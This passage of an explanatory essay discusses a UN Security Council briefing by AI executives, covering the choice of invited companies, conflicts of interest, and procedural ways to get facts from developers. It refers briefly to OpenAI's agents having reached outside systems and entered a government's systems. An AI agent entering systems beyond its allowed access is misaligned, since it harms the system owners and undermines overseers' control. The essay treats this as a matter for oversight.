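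France may have tried to hear from a wider range of companies. On the day of the meeting, Zhang (2026) reported in the Global Times, citing Reuters, that representatives of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief members. Neither company appears in 尚 and 谭's list of speakers, and the reason is unclear.

The reply about information justifies only part of what the executives did. Altman had special knowledge of what OpenAI's agents had done, but not of whether governments should choose voluntary standards or licences, and he had a large financial interest in that choice. The Council's rules of procedure let members invite people competent to supply information or other help, so members could ask executives mainly for facts.

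A Council president could propose changes for the next meeting, and no permanent member could veto them because invitations are procedural. Companies could answer written questions in advance, such as how many of their agents had reached outside systems and how long the companies took to notice. Independent investigators could comment on the answers, and a government whose systems an agent had entered could speak alongside the developer. The Council cannot put executives under oath, though, and they could decline to come. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may get more information from the company than the briefing did, because a court can order it to produce documents.
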